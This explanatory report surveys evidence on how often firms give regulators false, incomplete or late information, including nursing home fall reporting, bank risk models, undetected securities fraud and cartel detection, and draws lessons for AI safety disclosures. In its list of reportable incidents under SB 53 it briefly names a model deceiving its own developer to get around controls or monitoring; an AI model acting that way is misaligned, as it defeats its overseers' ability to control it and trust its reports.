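# How Often Firms Mislead Regulators, and What That Implies for AI Safety Disclosures

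## What counts as misleading a regulator?

Misleading a regulator means giving a public authority information that is false, materially incomplete, late or drawn from a rigged test, whether or not anyone proves intent. Regulators of medicines, cars, aircraft, nuclear plants and financial markets rely largely on documents written by the firms they oversee. It is hard to know how often these documents are misleading, because the famous cases, such as Volkswagen's diesel cars and Boeing's 737 MAX, are only the ones that somebody caught. Governments have also begun to require safety reports from the companies that build the most capable AI models, and those companies run many of the tests that the reports describe.

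### Why regulators rely on firms

A firm usually knows more about its product than an agency can find out. Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson (2004), in *Seeking Truth for Power*, say this advantage comes from the ordinary course of business, since a manufacturer runs its own tests, hears complaints from customers and workers, and owns the production line. They retell an episode from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), whose commissioner, David Kessler, wanted to show that cigarette makers were adding nicotine. FDA chemists tested tobacco, paper and filters hundreds of times, then spent weeks looking for mica particles that might have carried the extra nicotine. Neither effort produced anything useful. Kessler soon found much better information inside the industry.

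An agency needs legal authority to make firms hand over information, and the FDA had no general subpoena power when it tried to regulate tobacco. It also has to know what to ask for, since a firm that answers the exact question seldom volunteers more. Firms have reason to keep quiet, because the more a regulator learns about what they could do, the stricter the rules it can justify later, and they lose almost nothing by staying silent. Some firms avoid looking for hazards at all, because a study that reveals one may lead to an expensive remedy. But Coglianese and colleagues point out that a firm that can control a risk cheaply may gain by telling the regulator about it, since a new rule would hurt its competitors more.

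*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, also uses tobacco as its warning example. Cigarette companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful while their public campaigns stressed uncertainty. The report explicitly avoids attributing the same motives to AI companies. It recommends a "trust but verify" approach because companies know more than outsiders do, whatever their motives.

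### What AI companies report

A frontier AI company is one that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. California's *Senate Bill 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and puts heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A model evaluation tests what a model can do or how it behaves, for instance whether it can break into a computer network or give useful help with a biological weapon. When a company releases a model, it also publishes a system card describing the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

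An incident report tells an authority that something has gone wrong. SB 53 requires one for each "critical safety incident", a term that covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), and death or injury results
- a catastrophic risk turns into actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results
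- a model deceives its own developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke this, and in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

The form requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the company was using the model internally.

Governments might want much more than this. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024), whose lead author did the work at Google DeepMind, lists descriptions of current and upcoming training runs, evidence of dangerous capabilities, near misses, and failures of a company's internal review procedures. Outsiders can observe very little of this directly.

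### Five forms of misleading conduct

Suppose a firm makes gas heaters and must report their carbon monoxide emissions to a safety agency. It could mislead the agency in five ways.

- False statement: the firm reports 5 parts per million when its laboratory measured 40.
- Omission: it reports the emissions correctly and leaves out that burners have cracked in thirty customers' homes.
- Late report: it learns of a poisoning in January, has fifteen days to report it, and files in June.
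- Rigged test: it sends the test laboratory a heater with a hand-tuned burner that no customer will ever get.
- Selective choice of results: it tests twenty heaters and submits the five cleanest as "our test results".

Only the false statement requires a firm to say something untrue. The hand-tuned heater really did emit what the laboratory measured, and the five clean results are real. Misleading a regulator with true information is easy to overlook. Coglianese and colleagues, for example, deliberately simplify their model of the regulator's problem so that a firm either discloses everything truthfully or says nothing.

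Late disclosure matters when the regulator makes a decision before learning the truth, even though it can seem the mildest of the five. BioPharm International's *Data Integrity Violations Draw Strong FDA Rebukes* describes such a case at the drug company Novartis. Novartis evidently knew by March 2019 of errors in the data for Zolgensma, a treatment for infants with a severe muscle-wasting disease. It opened a formal investigation in May but didn't disclose its concerns until June, after the FDA had approved the drug on May 24. Novartis said it had investigated quickly. The delay was established by the time the article appeared, but the FDA was still examining whether staff had hidden the problem on purpose.

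### Honest error and optimistic judgement

An honest error is a wrong figure from a firm that took reasonable care and corrects the figure once it finds the mistake. If a technician at the heater company misreads a gauge and the company files a correction that week, the company has made an honest error. The error becomes an omission if the company notices it and doesn't correct it.

Regulators do not always distinguish deliberate deception from error. The FDA's definition of a "wrongful act" by an applicant includes untrue statements of material fact, but also data that are unreliable because of a pattern of errors, even if the cause is incompetence or negligence. This is sensible for the agency, because a reviewer cannot rely on either sloppy or forged data. But it means that a count of inaccurate filings can include honest mistakes as well as lies.

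Optimistic statements are harder to classify, because much of what a firm tells a regulator is opinion. The most careful treatment of when an opinion misleads is the Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, a US pharmacy company, had told investors that it believed its contracts were lawful, and the federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Court held that a sincere opinion does not become a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead if the company omits facts about its basis. "We believe our conduct is lawful" misleads if the company never consulted a lawyer or if its lawyers had advised the opposite, but not merely because one junior attorney had doubts when six senior colleagues approved.

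That case was about investors, but the reasoning seems to apply at least as strongly to regulators. The Supreme Court drew on an old common-law principle that when one side knows the facts better, its opinion implies that it knows facts which justify the opinion. A firm reporting on its own product nearly always knows the facts better than the regulator does.

The following invented AI case is borderline. A company tells a regulator, "We believe this model gives amateurs no meaningful help in making a pathogen." Its evidence is that the model scored 38% on a 200-question test, below the danger threshold of 50% that the company set itself. One of the company's seven evaluators objects that the testers did too little to bring out the model's full ability, because they allowed only one attempt per question and no tools. The other six disagree, and the company does not mention the objection.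 A year later, outside researchers get 61% from the same model.

On these facts, the statement was wrong but probably not misleading. The company ran a real test, sincerely held its view, and left out a minority opinion of the kind the Court thought readers would expect. Suppose instead that the dissenting evaluator had rerun all 200 questions before the filing, with ten attempts each, and got 57%. The company would then have had a result that contradicted its statement, and leaving it out would have been misleading even if the other six evaluators sincerely thought the rerun was flawed.

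A harder case lies in between, such as when the evaluator reran only 20 questions and the model got 12 right. That is 60%, but with so few questions the model's true score could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 39% to 78%, so the result does not show that the model is over the threshold. The stronger argument is that the company should still report the result, because it bears directly on the authority's decision, one sentence could give both the number and its weakness, and nobody outside the company can know it exists. However, a court would be unlikely to treat leaving it out as deceit.

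### Materiality and knowledge

How far such a case can go depends partly on materiality, which means whether the information could have affected the decision. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Materiality*, an archived page from its manual for prosecutors, explains that a falsehood is material if it has a natural tendency to influence the decision or is capable of doing so, whether or not it actually did. A false name on a passport application is material even if a suspicious clerk ignores it. In a system card, a wrong release date would rarely be material, but reporting a score of 38% when the true score was 57% plainly would be if the threshold were 50%.

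Knowledge concerns what the firm's people knew when they made the report, and rules differ in how much of it they require. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) *Completeness and accuracy of information* requires the information a licensee provides to be "complete and accurate in all material respects", with no mention of state of mind. A separate rule, in the NRC (2010) edition of its regulations, covers people who deliberately submit information they know to be incomplete or inaccurate. A faulty report on a reactor valve could be enough by itself to show a breach of the accuracy rule, but showing a breach of the rule on deliberate submission would also require evidence of what the report's author knew.

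Legal findings of deceit are much rarer than misleading conduct, partly because it is hard to prove what someone knew. In *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) list three elements that US legal practice requires to call misconduct fraud: misrepresentation, materiality and intent. They can find evidence of misrepresentation and set a minimum threshold for materiality. They cannot show intent, because only a court can establish it and all the cases they study settled before a court did so. One reason is that directors' and officers' insurance does not cover executives whom a court convicts, which gives everyone on the defence side a strong reason to settle. Dyck and colleagues therefore use the term "alleged fraud" for everything they count.

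The wording of a statute can further narrow what counts as misleading. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), a man had borrowed $219,000 from a bank in three loans. After the bank failed, he told the firm collecting the debt for a federal agency that he had borrowed $110,000, the size of the first loan. Prosecutors charged him under a law that bans "any false statement" to influence the agency but does not mention misleading ones. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the law does not cover statements that are true but misleading. One example from the argument was a surgeon who says "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died. The Court sent the case back to the lower court to consider whether the man's statement was actually false. Many other statutes do cover misleading statements, including SB 53, which makes an exception for statements that a company made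 in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

An allegation, an admission and a court's finding are different kinds of evidence. If a firm settles without admitting or denying the claims, they remain allegations, however large the payment.

### Prevalence, detection and punishment

Prevalence is the share of firms, or of required reports, that are misleading in a given period, whether or not anyone notices. The detection rate is the share of misleading conduct that ever comes to light. A further quantity is the share of detected cases that end in punishment. The public sees only the product of the first two:

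known cases = number of firms × prevalence × detection rate

Take two industries with 1,000 firms each.

| | Firms that mislead | Detection rate | Known cases | Share punished | Punished cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Industry A | 20 (2%) | 50% | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| Industry B | 200 (20%) | 5% | 10 | 50% | 5 |

Both industries have ten scandals and five penalties, though firms in industry B mislead ten times as often. If B's regulator hired more inspectors and raised its detection rate to 10%, known cases would double to twenty, and misconduct would appear to have surged even though firms were behaving as before.

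Dyck and colleagues rearrange the formula so that prevalence equals the share of firms caught divided by the detection rate. The share caught is on record, but estimating the detection rate requires an independent way of finding cases that normally go undetected. Without one, the ten known cases show only that at least 1% of firms misled.

Misleading conduct is more likely to be discovered the longer it lasts. The annual detection rate is the chance that ongoing misleading conduct comes to light within a given year. At a constant rate of 10%, conduct that lasts five years has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9^5) of being discovered while it continues. A young industry may have few known cases partly because few of its reports have been around long enough for anyone to contradict them.

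Even the number of known cases depends on who counts them. Dyck and colleagues cite figures showing that between 2001 and 2014, the US Securities and Exchange Commission published an average of 54 accounting and auditing enforcement releases a year, while investors filed about 220 securities class actions. The commission's count is probably too low because it lacks the budget to pursue every fraud, while the class actions may include firms that did nothing wrong, since some of the suits were surely weak.

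## How often are required reports false, missing or late?

For some kinds of report, researchers can check each filing against a record that someone else made for another purpose, so they don't have to rely on known cases. For example, a hospital bills Medicare, the US public insurance for older and disabled people, for treating a broken hip whether or not the nursing home reported the fall. Researchers can also compare a bank's forecast of loan defaults with the defaults that occurred. Such comparisons exist for only a few reporting duties, and the error rates are high. US nursing homes leave out about two in five serious falls, and large German banks forecast too few defaults in every year from 2008 to 2012.

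### Nursing homes and serious falls

Nursing homes that take public insurance must regularly assess each resident on a standard form. When a resident goes into hospital, the home has 14 days to complete a discharge assessment and another 14 to send it to the federal agency that runs Medicare. The form asks whether the resident has had a fall with major injury. The agency publishes each home's fall rate on a website that families use to choose a home, so a home that reports all its falls looks worse than one that doesn't.

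The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) checked nursing homes' reports of falls against hospital bills. *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (HHS OIG, 2025) covers 42,236 falls between July 2022 and June 2023 that put a resident in hospital with a fracture or similar injury. The homes did not report 18,369 of them. One large home in New York reported only 3 of its 13 falls. Its published fall rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, and it had the top rating of five stars.

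Earlier studies found much the same. Sanghavi, a University of Chicago researcher, searched nearly 88.7 million Medicare admissions claims from 2011 to 2015 for major injury falls that happened in a nursing home and sent the resident to hospital. She found 150,828, of which the homes had reported 57.5%, according to UChicago Medicine's *Significant underreporting in safety data found on Nursing Home Compare website*. A follow-up, *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities*, found a reporting rate of 60.0% for 98,669 falls among long-stay residents. Home health agencies seem to be no better. HHS OIG (2026) cites its own 2023 finding that they had not accurately reported 55% of serious falls.

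It is much less clear whether homes hide falls on purpose, and HHS OIG did not try to determine why falls went unreported. Homes with the lowest published fall rates failed to report almost two-thirds of their falls, while homes with the highest rates failed to report about one-third. HHS OIG concludes that low published rates probably come from missing reports rather than safer care. That seems right, but a home that forgets to report falls also has a low rate, so the pattern isn't evidence of intent. For-profit homes failed to report 45% of falls, nonprofits 39% and government homes 33%. These differences fit a financial motive but are not large.

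Nursing homes failed to report 54% of falls among residents who stayed 100 days or less, but only 27% among those who stayed longer. This points away from deliberate hiding, because only the long-stay fall rate counts towards a home's star rating, and a home trying to protect its stars would hide those falls first. Matching errors may also explain some of the unreported short-stay falls. HHS OIG counted people who entered hospital within a day of leaving the nursing home, and a few of them could have fallen in their own homes.

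UChicago Medicine says a fall is a discrete event, which makes it easier to identify than an infection or a pressure ulcer. Yet in the follow-up study, homes reported 67.7% of the severe pressure ulcers that led to hospital stays, a higher share than for falls. The missing reports are therefore not due to falls being hard to record. Reporting also varies widely by location. Homes in South Dakota failed to report 21% of falls, compared with 64% in Washington, DC. HHS OIG thinks some states may train or inspect homes better. The Medicare agency agreed to make the data more accurate, but HHS OIG still lists both of its recommendations as unimplemented.

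The nursing home rule covers a well-defined, severe event and sets a fixed deadline, yet homes still miss 43% of cases. A narrow definition may be necessary for good reporting, but it is clearly not enough. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) makes the common proposal that mandatory incident reporting for AI start with narrowly defined, severe events, since vague duties discourage reporting or produce poor reports. It also stresses that reporting has to be in the reporter's interest.

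### Banks that calculate their own risk

Reports of falls record whether an event happened. An AI company's risk assessment is more like the forecasts that large banks produce with their own models and send to their supervisors. A higher risk estimate can cost either kind of firm money.

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb the losses when loans go bad. Under Basel II, an international agreement which Germany put into effect in 2007, a large bank can use its own models to estimate the probability that each borrower will default within the next year. The lower the probability, the less capital the bank needs for the loan. Supervisors must first approve each model, and the bank must show that it has already used the model internally for at least three years.

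Banks also model their trading risk and report a figure called value-at-risk, the loss their portfolio should exceed on only one trading day in 100. The capital they need for trading is a multiple of this figure, so here too a bank needs less capital if it reports less risk.

### Reported risk and actual losses

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) uses the German central bank's register of large loans. Of the 1,603 banks in the sample, 45 had adopted the model-based approach, and they made about half of the loans. Where the models determined how much capital a bank needed, the banks forecast, on average over 2008 to 2012, that 1.8% of borrowers would default within a year. The actual rate was between 2.1% and 3.0%.

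Banks' forecasts were furthest off for the loans they called safest. In the quarter of loans with the lowest reported risk, banks forecast that 0.06% would default, and about 0.53% did, almost nine times as many. Errors in this group affect required capital most, because the formula that converts default probabilities into capital is steepest at low probabilities. Behn and colleagues made a rough calculation that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital, a 76% increase, if supervisors had used actual default rates for the unsecured part of these loans.

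The same 45 banks also made forecasts for loans that they had not yet moved to the new system, where the forecast had no effect on capital. Those forecasts were close to the truth in 2008 and slightly too pessimistic in the following years. Germany's recession in this period therefore probably doesn't explain the errors in the forecasts that did affect capital.

Banks' trading-risk figures look far better at first. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) examines 497 quarterly reports from 16 large banks in the US, Canada and Europe between 2002 and 2013. If a bank's value-at-risk figure is accurate, losses should exceed it on 1% of trading days, or 0.63 times in a quarter of about 63 trading days. The actual average was 0.54, which is close to that.

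That average is misleading because it combines calm years with the financial crisis. Losses exceeded the reported figure an average of only 0.09 times per quarter from 2002 to 2006, 1.52 times during the crisis of 2007 to 2009, and 0.15 times from 2010 to 2013. The banks seem to have overstated their risk in the calm years and badly understated it in the crisis.

### Did the need for capital cause the errors?

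The German data come close to an experiment. Supervisors approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, so for several years a company could have loans from one bank whose capital requirement depended on its forecast and another whose requirement didn't. Both banks had to estimate the probability that the company would default within a year. Behn and colleagues found that for the same company in the same year, forecasts that affected capital were 22% to 29% lower than forecasts that didn't. If the second bank's forecast was 1%, the first bank's would typically be between 0.71% and 0.78%.

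In the US, several banks often share one large loan, and each reports its own estimate of the borrower's risk. *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2014) compared the estimates of 15 banks on 14,870 such loans. The lowest bank's estimates averaged 25% below the median for the same loans, and the highest bank's averaged 69% above it. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, especially for private companies, about which there is less public information. The journal version, *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (Plosser and Santos, 2018), also finds that banks with less capital report less risk.

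However, the median of several banks' estimates can itself be wrong. If all 15 banks had halved their estimates, the percentage differences between them would have stayed the same. The US comparison therefore measures how far banks disagree and which ones gave relatively low estimates, but not how many estimates were wrong.

Begley and colleagues found the same connection with capital in trading. When a bank's equity fell by one standard deviation, its losses exceeded its reported risk figure 1.17 more times in the following quarter, more than double the usual number. With some simplifying assumptions, this corresponds to underreporting risk by about 20%. Losses should exceed an accurate figure on one day in 100 however risky the portfolio is, because the figure should rise with the risk. Bigger gambles by banks short of money therefore don't explain the result.

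Plosser and Santos argue that bad management and bad models don't explain the low risk estimates from banks short of capital. Incompetence should produce errors in both directions, but these banks' estimates are too low relative to their peers'. The pattern also holds in comparisons of the same bank over time.

Begley and colleagues try to answer the objection by using the way penalties are set. A bank faces no penalty if its losses exceed its reported figure up to four times in a year, but from the fifth time it faces extra scrutiny and a higher capital requirement. A bank that already expects to reach five has less reason to be careful. Banks on course to stay below five exceeded their figure 0.28 times on average in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 times for banks on course to reach it. They argue that incentives change suddenly at this threshold, while the quality of a bank's model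 does not.

This is weaker evidence than the German comparison. The second group had only 24 quarterly observations, and a bank that has already exceeded its figure several times may well have a worse model. The gap stayed about as large when Begley and colleagues looked only at banks closer to the threshold, which strengthens the evidence but doesn't make it conclusive.

### Whether the banks knew

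The best evidence that German banks knew about the extra risk is the interest they charged. Rates averaged 8.8% on loans where the low forecasts reduced capital, against 7.9% on the others, and the difference remained when Behn and colleagues compared loans to the same company in the same year. Supervisors did not see these rates. A default forecast is an opinion about the future, and like the opinions in the Omnicare case, it can mislead if the firm has evidence against it. A bank seems to be in roughly that position when it reports a low default risk to its supervisor but charges the borrower for a higher one.

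Each bank's forecasts for its new loans could be too low even if every bank reported honestly. A company looking for a loan tends to choose the bank with the best offer, which is often the bank whose model is too optimistic about that company. Behn and colleagues cannot rule this out, though they think the interest rates are evidence that it isn't the whole explanation.

Another possible explanation is that the rules were too rigid, but the evidence leans against it. Banks had to keep using approved models, and overriding them often would attract the supervisor's attention, while loan officers could adjust interest rates as soon as they heard bad news. If rigidity were the problem, banks with more freedom in their models should have done better. Instead, the loans for which banks estimated more of the inputs themselves tended to need less capital and lose more money, although this difference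 was mostly not statistically significant under the strictest controls.

The forecasting errors were concentrated in new loans. In 2009, forecasts for loans made in the year after the reform understated defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more than forecasts for loans made in the year before. Banks did not cut their estimates for existing borrowers when a portfolio moved to the new system; supervisors could easily have noticed such a cut. Behn and colleagues suggest that staff may have left out unfavourable judgements that were hard for anyone else to check, such as doubts about a company's managers. They say their paper is not about outright fraud. The pattern across thousands of loans is strong evidence that incentives affected the reports, but it cannot show that any particular forecast was dishonest.

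Supervisors had approved all these models and still missed the problem. They had hundreds of models to check, one at a time, and safe loans rarely default. An imaginary portfolio of 200 loans in the safest group would have about one default every eight years by the banks' forecast, but about one a year at the actual rate. A default in the first year would prove little, because even an accurate forecast of 0.06% gives an 11% chance of at least one. Behn and colleagues could see the error because they looked at all the banks together. An AI company's estimate of a rare catastrophe would be even harder to check this way, since there would be few or no events to compare it with.

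### Why the rates differ and should not be averaged

| Source | What firms reported | Checked against | Sample | Result | Evidence of intent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HHS OIG | Serious falls in nursing homes, 2022–23 | Hospital bills | 42,236 falls | 43% missing | Unclear |
| Sanghavi's 2020 study | Serious falls in nursing homes, 2011–15 | Hospital bills | 150,828 falls | 42.5% missing | Unclear |
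| *Underreporting of Quality Measures and Associated Facility Characteristics and Racial Disparities* | Severe pressure ulcers in nursing homes | Hospital bills | 39,894 hospital stays | 32.3% missing | Unclear |
| HHS OIG | Serious falls among home health patients | Hospital bills | Medicare patients | 55% not accurately reported | Unclear |
| Behn and colleagues | Default forecasts, Germany, 2008–12 | Forecasts for the same company that did not affect capital; actual defaults | 45 banks | 22–29% lower; below actual defaults every year | Fairly strong for banks as a group |
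| Begley and colleagues | Trading risk, 2002–13 | The banks' later losses | 16 banks, 497 quarters | Exceeded 0.54 times a quarter (0.63 expected), but 1.52 times in 2007–09 | Moderate |
| Plosser and Santos | Default forecasts, US, 2010–13 | Other banks' forecasts for the same loan | 15 banks, 14,870 loans | Bank averages from 25% below to 69% above the median | Moderate |

These results can't be meaningfully averaged because they measure different things. The nursing home figures are shares of events that never reached the authority, while the German figure of 22% to 29% is the size of the understatement in forecasts that banks did submit. None of these studies measured how late reports were, so they don't provide a rate of late filing.

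The share of reports that are missing also differs from the share of firms that leave reports out. Homes in the follow-up study left out 40% of falls, but 69.9% of homes reported less than 80% of theirs. If every home had three serious falls in a year, and each fall had a 43% chance of going unreported, independently of the others, about 43% of reports would be missing, but about 81% of homes would break the rule by leaving out at least one (1 − 0.57^3).

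Researchers also don't choose which reporting duties to study at random. HHS OIG picked falls because people had long suspected that the data were inaccurate, and because the data could be checked against hospital bills. Choosing duties already under suspicion probably makes the measured rates higher than average. Choosing duties that can be checked could make them lower, since a firm takes a bigger risk by hiding an event when it knows someone else has a record of it. Where no outside record exists, misreporting may be more common than in any row of the table. It isn't obvious which effect is larger.

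The rate can change a great deal even within one group of firms, as it did for the trading banks in the financial crisis. The link between low capital and exceeding the reported figure also became much stronger during the crisis. In the last quarter of 2008, just after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed, a bank with equity one standard deviation lower exceeded its reported figure 4.35 more times, compared with about one more time in other quarters.

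## How much of it is never detected?

Most company reports can't be checked against outside evidence such as a hospital bill or a loan default, so researchers have to infer how much misleading conduct goes undetected. The best-known estimate is that about two-thirds of frauds at large US companies are never detected. For price-fixing cartels, estimates of the chance of detection in any one year mostly fall between 10% and 23%, and these are probably too high.

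### The collapse of Arthur Andersen

In 2001 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies, including Enron, an energy company whose accounting scandal broke that autumn. Andersen collapsed soon afterwards, and its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed. Journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) were also searching these companies for other scandals.

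Dyck and colleagues used this burst of scrutiny to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden. They compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with assets above $750 million. They counted frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. The extra scrutiny could not have deterred these frauds, because they started before anyone expected it.

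The formula for known cases, written as a share of firms, applies to each group:

share of ordinary firms caught = prevalence × normal detection rate

share of former Andersen clients caught = prevalence × detection rate under scrutiny

Dyck and colleagues assume that fraud was equally common in both groups, and that scrutiny exposed all of it at the former Andersen clients, so that the detection rate in the second line is 100%. Dividing the first line by the second then removes prevalence:

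normal detection rate = share of ordinary firms caught ÷ share of former Andersen clients caught

For example, if fraud were detected at 1% of ordinary firms and 3% of former Andersen clients, the normal detection rate would be one third. The actual estimates depend on what counts as fraud.

| Type of misconduct | Cases exposed | Estimated normal detection rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securities fraud exposed by an auditor | 21 | 29% |
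| Corrections to published accounts, excluding clerical errors | 168 | 34% |
| All securities fraud class actions | 63 | 47% |
| Accounting cases brought by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | 59 | 52% |

Dyck and colleagues' best estimate is 33%, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. It combines the first two rows because a new auditor is most likely to find bad accounting. Some of the other cases have little to do with the accounts. For example, shareholders sued the auction house Sotheby's for not disclosing that much of its revenue depended on fixing prices with its rival Christie's. A stricter auditor probably wouldn't have discovered that.

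### From one third detected to one firm in ten

In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.4% of large US listed companies were committing a securities fraud that later came to light. These detected cases are alleged frauds that companies settled for at least $3 million each. Dividing 3.4% by 0.33, the estimated share of frauds that are detected, gives the main result that about 10% of large US listed companies were committing securities fraud in any given year (interval 7% to 14%).

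The same division gives a much higher figure for accounting violations. About 13.5% of companies had errors in their accounts that they later corrected, which implies that 41% had errors, corrected or not, in an average year (interval 30% to 55%). The 41% includes any misreporting more serious than a clerical slip, and Dyck and colleagues warn against reading it as the share of companies that seriously misreport.

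The 10% estimate combines a count of all securities fraud cases with a detection rate for accounting problems. Using the 47% detection rate for class actions instead would give 7.2%, so the choice of rate raises the estimate by about 40%. Dyck and colleagues have a good reason to prefer the lower rate, since the scrutiny of Andersen's clients probably missed many cases like Sotheby's.

Prevalence changed with the economy, falling from an estimated 15% of companies in 2000–2001 to 7% in 2004–2005. Dyck and colleagues have also revised their estimates over time. Their August 2014 draft put the detection rate at one quarter and prevalence at one company in seven.

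### Why the hidden share is a minimum

Dyck and colleagues call their estimate of undetected fraud a lower bound because the scrutiny of former Andersen clients surely missed some fraud. One reason to expect this is that about a quarter of the clients kept the same audit partner, who took the account to a new firm. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud at these clients, the normal detection rate would be 80% of 33%, or about 27%, and prevalence would be nearly 13%.

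After the scandals at Enron and the telephone company WorldCom, regulators and auditors probably looked harder at all companies, including those in the comparison group. That would have exposed more fraud than usual in that group and made the normal detection rate look too high.

### Were Andersen's clients typical?

The estimate would be badly wrong if Andersen's clients had committed more fraud than other firms to begin with. If they had committed three times as much, scrutiny might have made no difference.

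Dyck and colleagues compared Andersen's clients with other companies in 1998–2000, before Andersen collapsed. Andersen's clients had more debt, and more of them were utilities and fewer were banks. They did not show significantly more fraud on any of eight measures. Detected securities fraud, for instance, affected 7.0% of Andersen's clients and 8.5% of the others.

Detected fraud is weak evidence of whether Andersen's clients cheated more than other companies, because a lax auditor's clients might cheat more and still get caught less. Two of the other measures avoid this problem because they are statistical scores that flag suspicious patterns in a company's accounts, whether or not anyone accuses it of wrongdoing. Andersen's clients looked no more suspicious than other companies on either score.

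Corrected accounts were somewhat more common among Andersen's clients than among other companies (16.4% against 13.7%), though chance could explain the gap. If the difference is real, the estimated detection rate for this type of misconduct would be about 40% rather than 34%, and most of it would still go undetected.

Location and industry could also have distorted the comparison. Earlier research had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's office in Houston, Enron's home city, than among clients of the other big auditors there. Leaving out all Texas companies changed the detection rates by only a few percentage points. Leaving out one industry at a time kept the rate for corrected accounts between 31% and 37%. However, leaving out communications and transport companies raised the rate for fraud exposed by auditors from 29% to 59%. There were only 21 such cases, so a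 handful of companies could change the rate substantially.

The most useful check is to repeat the comparison for 2004–2006, when the special scrutiny had faded. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, they should still have been caught more often. The two groups were caught about equally often when measured by corrected accounts and SEC cases. For class actions, ordinary companies were still caught only 63% as often as former Andersen clients. With 53 cases, that gap could easily be chance, but it is another reason to put more weight on the accounting figures.

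Among smaller companies, the detection rate for corrected accounts was similar, at 42%. The rate for class actions was only 29%, probably because lawyers have less reason to sue a company that can't pay much.

Most of the other estimates that Dyck and colleagues review suggest that between 10% and 18% of companies commit fraud. Answers to one survey of 169 finance chiefs implied that 18% of companies manage their earnings to misrepresent performance. One outlier, a statistical model, implies that 73% of chief executives manipulate their accounts and that only 6% of the manipulation is detected. That study used a broader definition, closer to accounting violations than to fraud.

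The evidence that most of this misconduct stays hidden is strong. The exact figure of one third is much less secure.

### What caught cartels reveal

A cartel is a secret agreement between competitors, usually to fix prices or divide up customers. When an authority punishes one, its decision normally records when the cartel started and ended. The economists Peter Bryant and Woodrow Eckard showed in 1991 how to turn those dates into an annual detection rate. If authorities had a good chance of catching a cartel in any given year, few cartels would last long. Bryant and Eckard assumed that this chance stays the same however old the cartel is, which makes the detection rate roughly one divided by the average duration in years.

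*Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) applied the method to 44 cartels that Peru's competition authority had punished. The cartels lasted 3.5 years on average. That gives a rate of 0.29 endings per cartel per year (1/3.5), or a 25% chance that a given cartel ends within the next twelve months (1 − e^−0.29). The confidence interval for that chance is 18% to 31%.

Detection rates elsewhere are lower. Bryant and Eckard estimated that US authorities caught at most 13% to 17% of cartels a year between 1961 and 1988. In *Cartels*, Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008) estimated an annual rate of 12.9% to 13.3%, using data on cartels that the European Commission had convicted since 1969.

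Nobody knows how long uncaught cartels last, so a detection rate estimated from the caught ones can be too high. For example, there might be 50 careless cartels, each with a 30% chance of exposure every year, and 50 careful ones that run for ten years and never get caught. A researcher would see only the careless cartels, which last about 3.3 years on average, and would estimate an annual detection rate of 30%. But the careless cartels would operate for about 167 years in total and the careful ones for 500. The authority would catch 50 cartels in those 667 years, so the true rate would be only 7.5% a year.

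The method also assumes that a cartel ends when it is detected. Some cartels end because the members quarrel, and the authority finds out later. Joseph Harrington and Yanhao Wei pointed out in 2017 that earlier studies had confused the chance of collapse with the chance of being caught. Both problems make the published rates too high, so they are best read as upper limits.

Estimates for Peru also show how misleading the method can be. Galano and García Oré estimated an annual detection rate of 61% under the country's first competition law and 17% under its successor. This doesn't necessarily mean the authority became worse at its job, because the cartels it punished under the first law had been much shorter, and the formula produces high detection rates from short durations whatever their cause. The later law made it practical for cartel members to confess in return for leniency, which may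 have exposed older and more stable cartels.

### Counting cartels like fish

Ecologists have another way to estimate a hidden population. Suppose they catch 100 fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 20 of the next 100 fish they catch have marks, the 100 marked fish are probably about a fifth of the population, so the lake holds around 500.

Ormosi (2011), in *A tip of the iceberg?*, applied a more advanced version to companies that the European Commission caught in cartels more than once. A company caught in 1990 and 1992 but not in 1991 was probably still a potential offender in 1991, and the authority missed it that year. Ormosi combined many such histories to estimate a separate detection rate for each year, whereas Bryant and Eckard's method gives one constant rate. The data covered 492 companies, 94 of them repeat offenders.

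The estimated detection rate was below 20% in all but three years between 1985 and 2005, and often below 10%. It peaked around 1993 and 1998, close to when the US and the EU introduced leniency programmes, though Ormosi offers the programmes only as a possible explanation for the peaks. The journal version, *A Tip of the Iceberg?* (2014), uses a larger set of 588 companies caught up to 2009. Galano and García Oré summarise its result as 10% to 20% a year.

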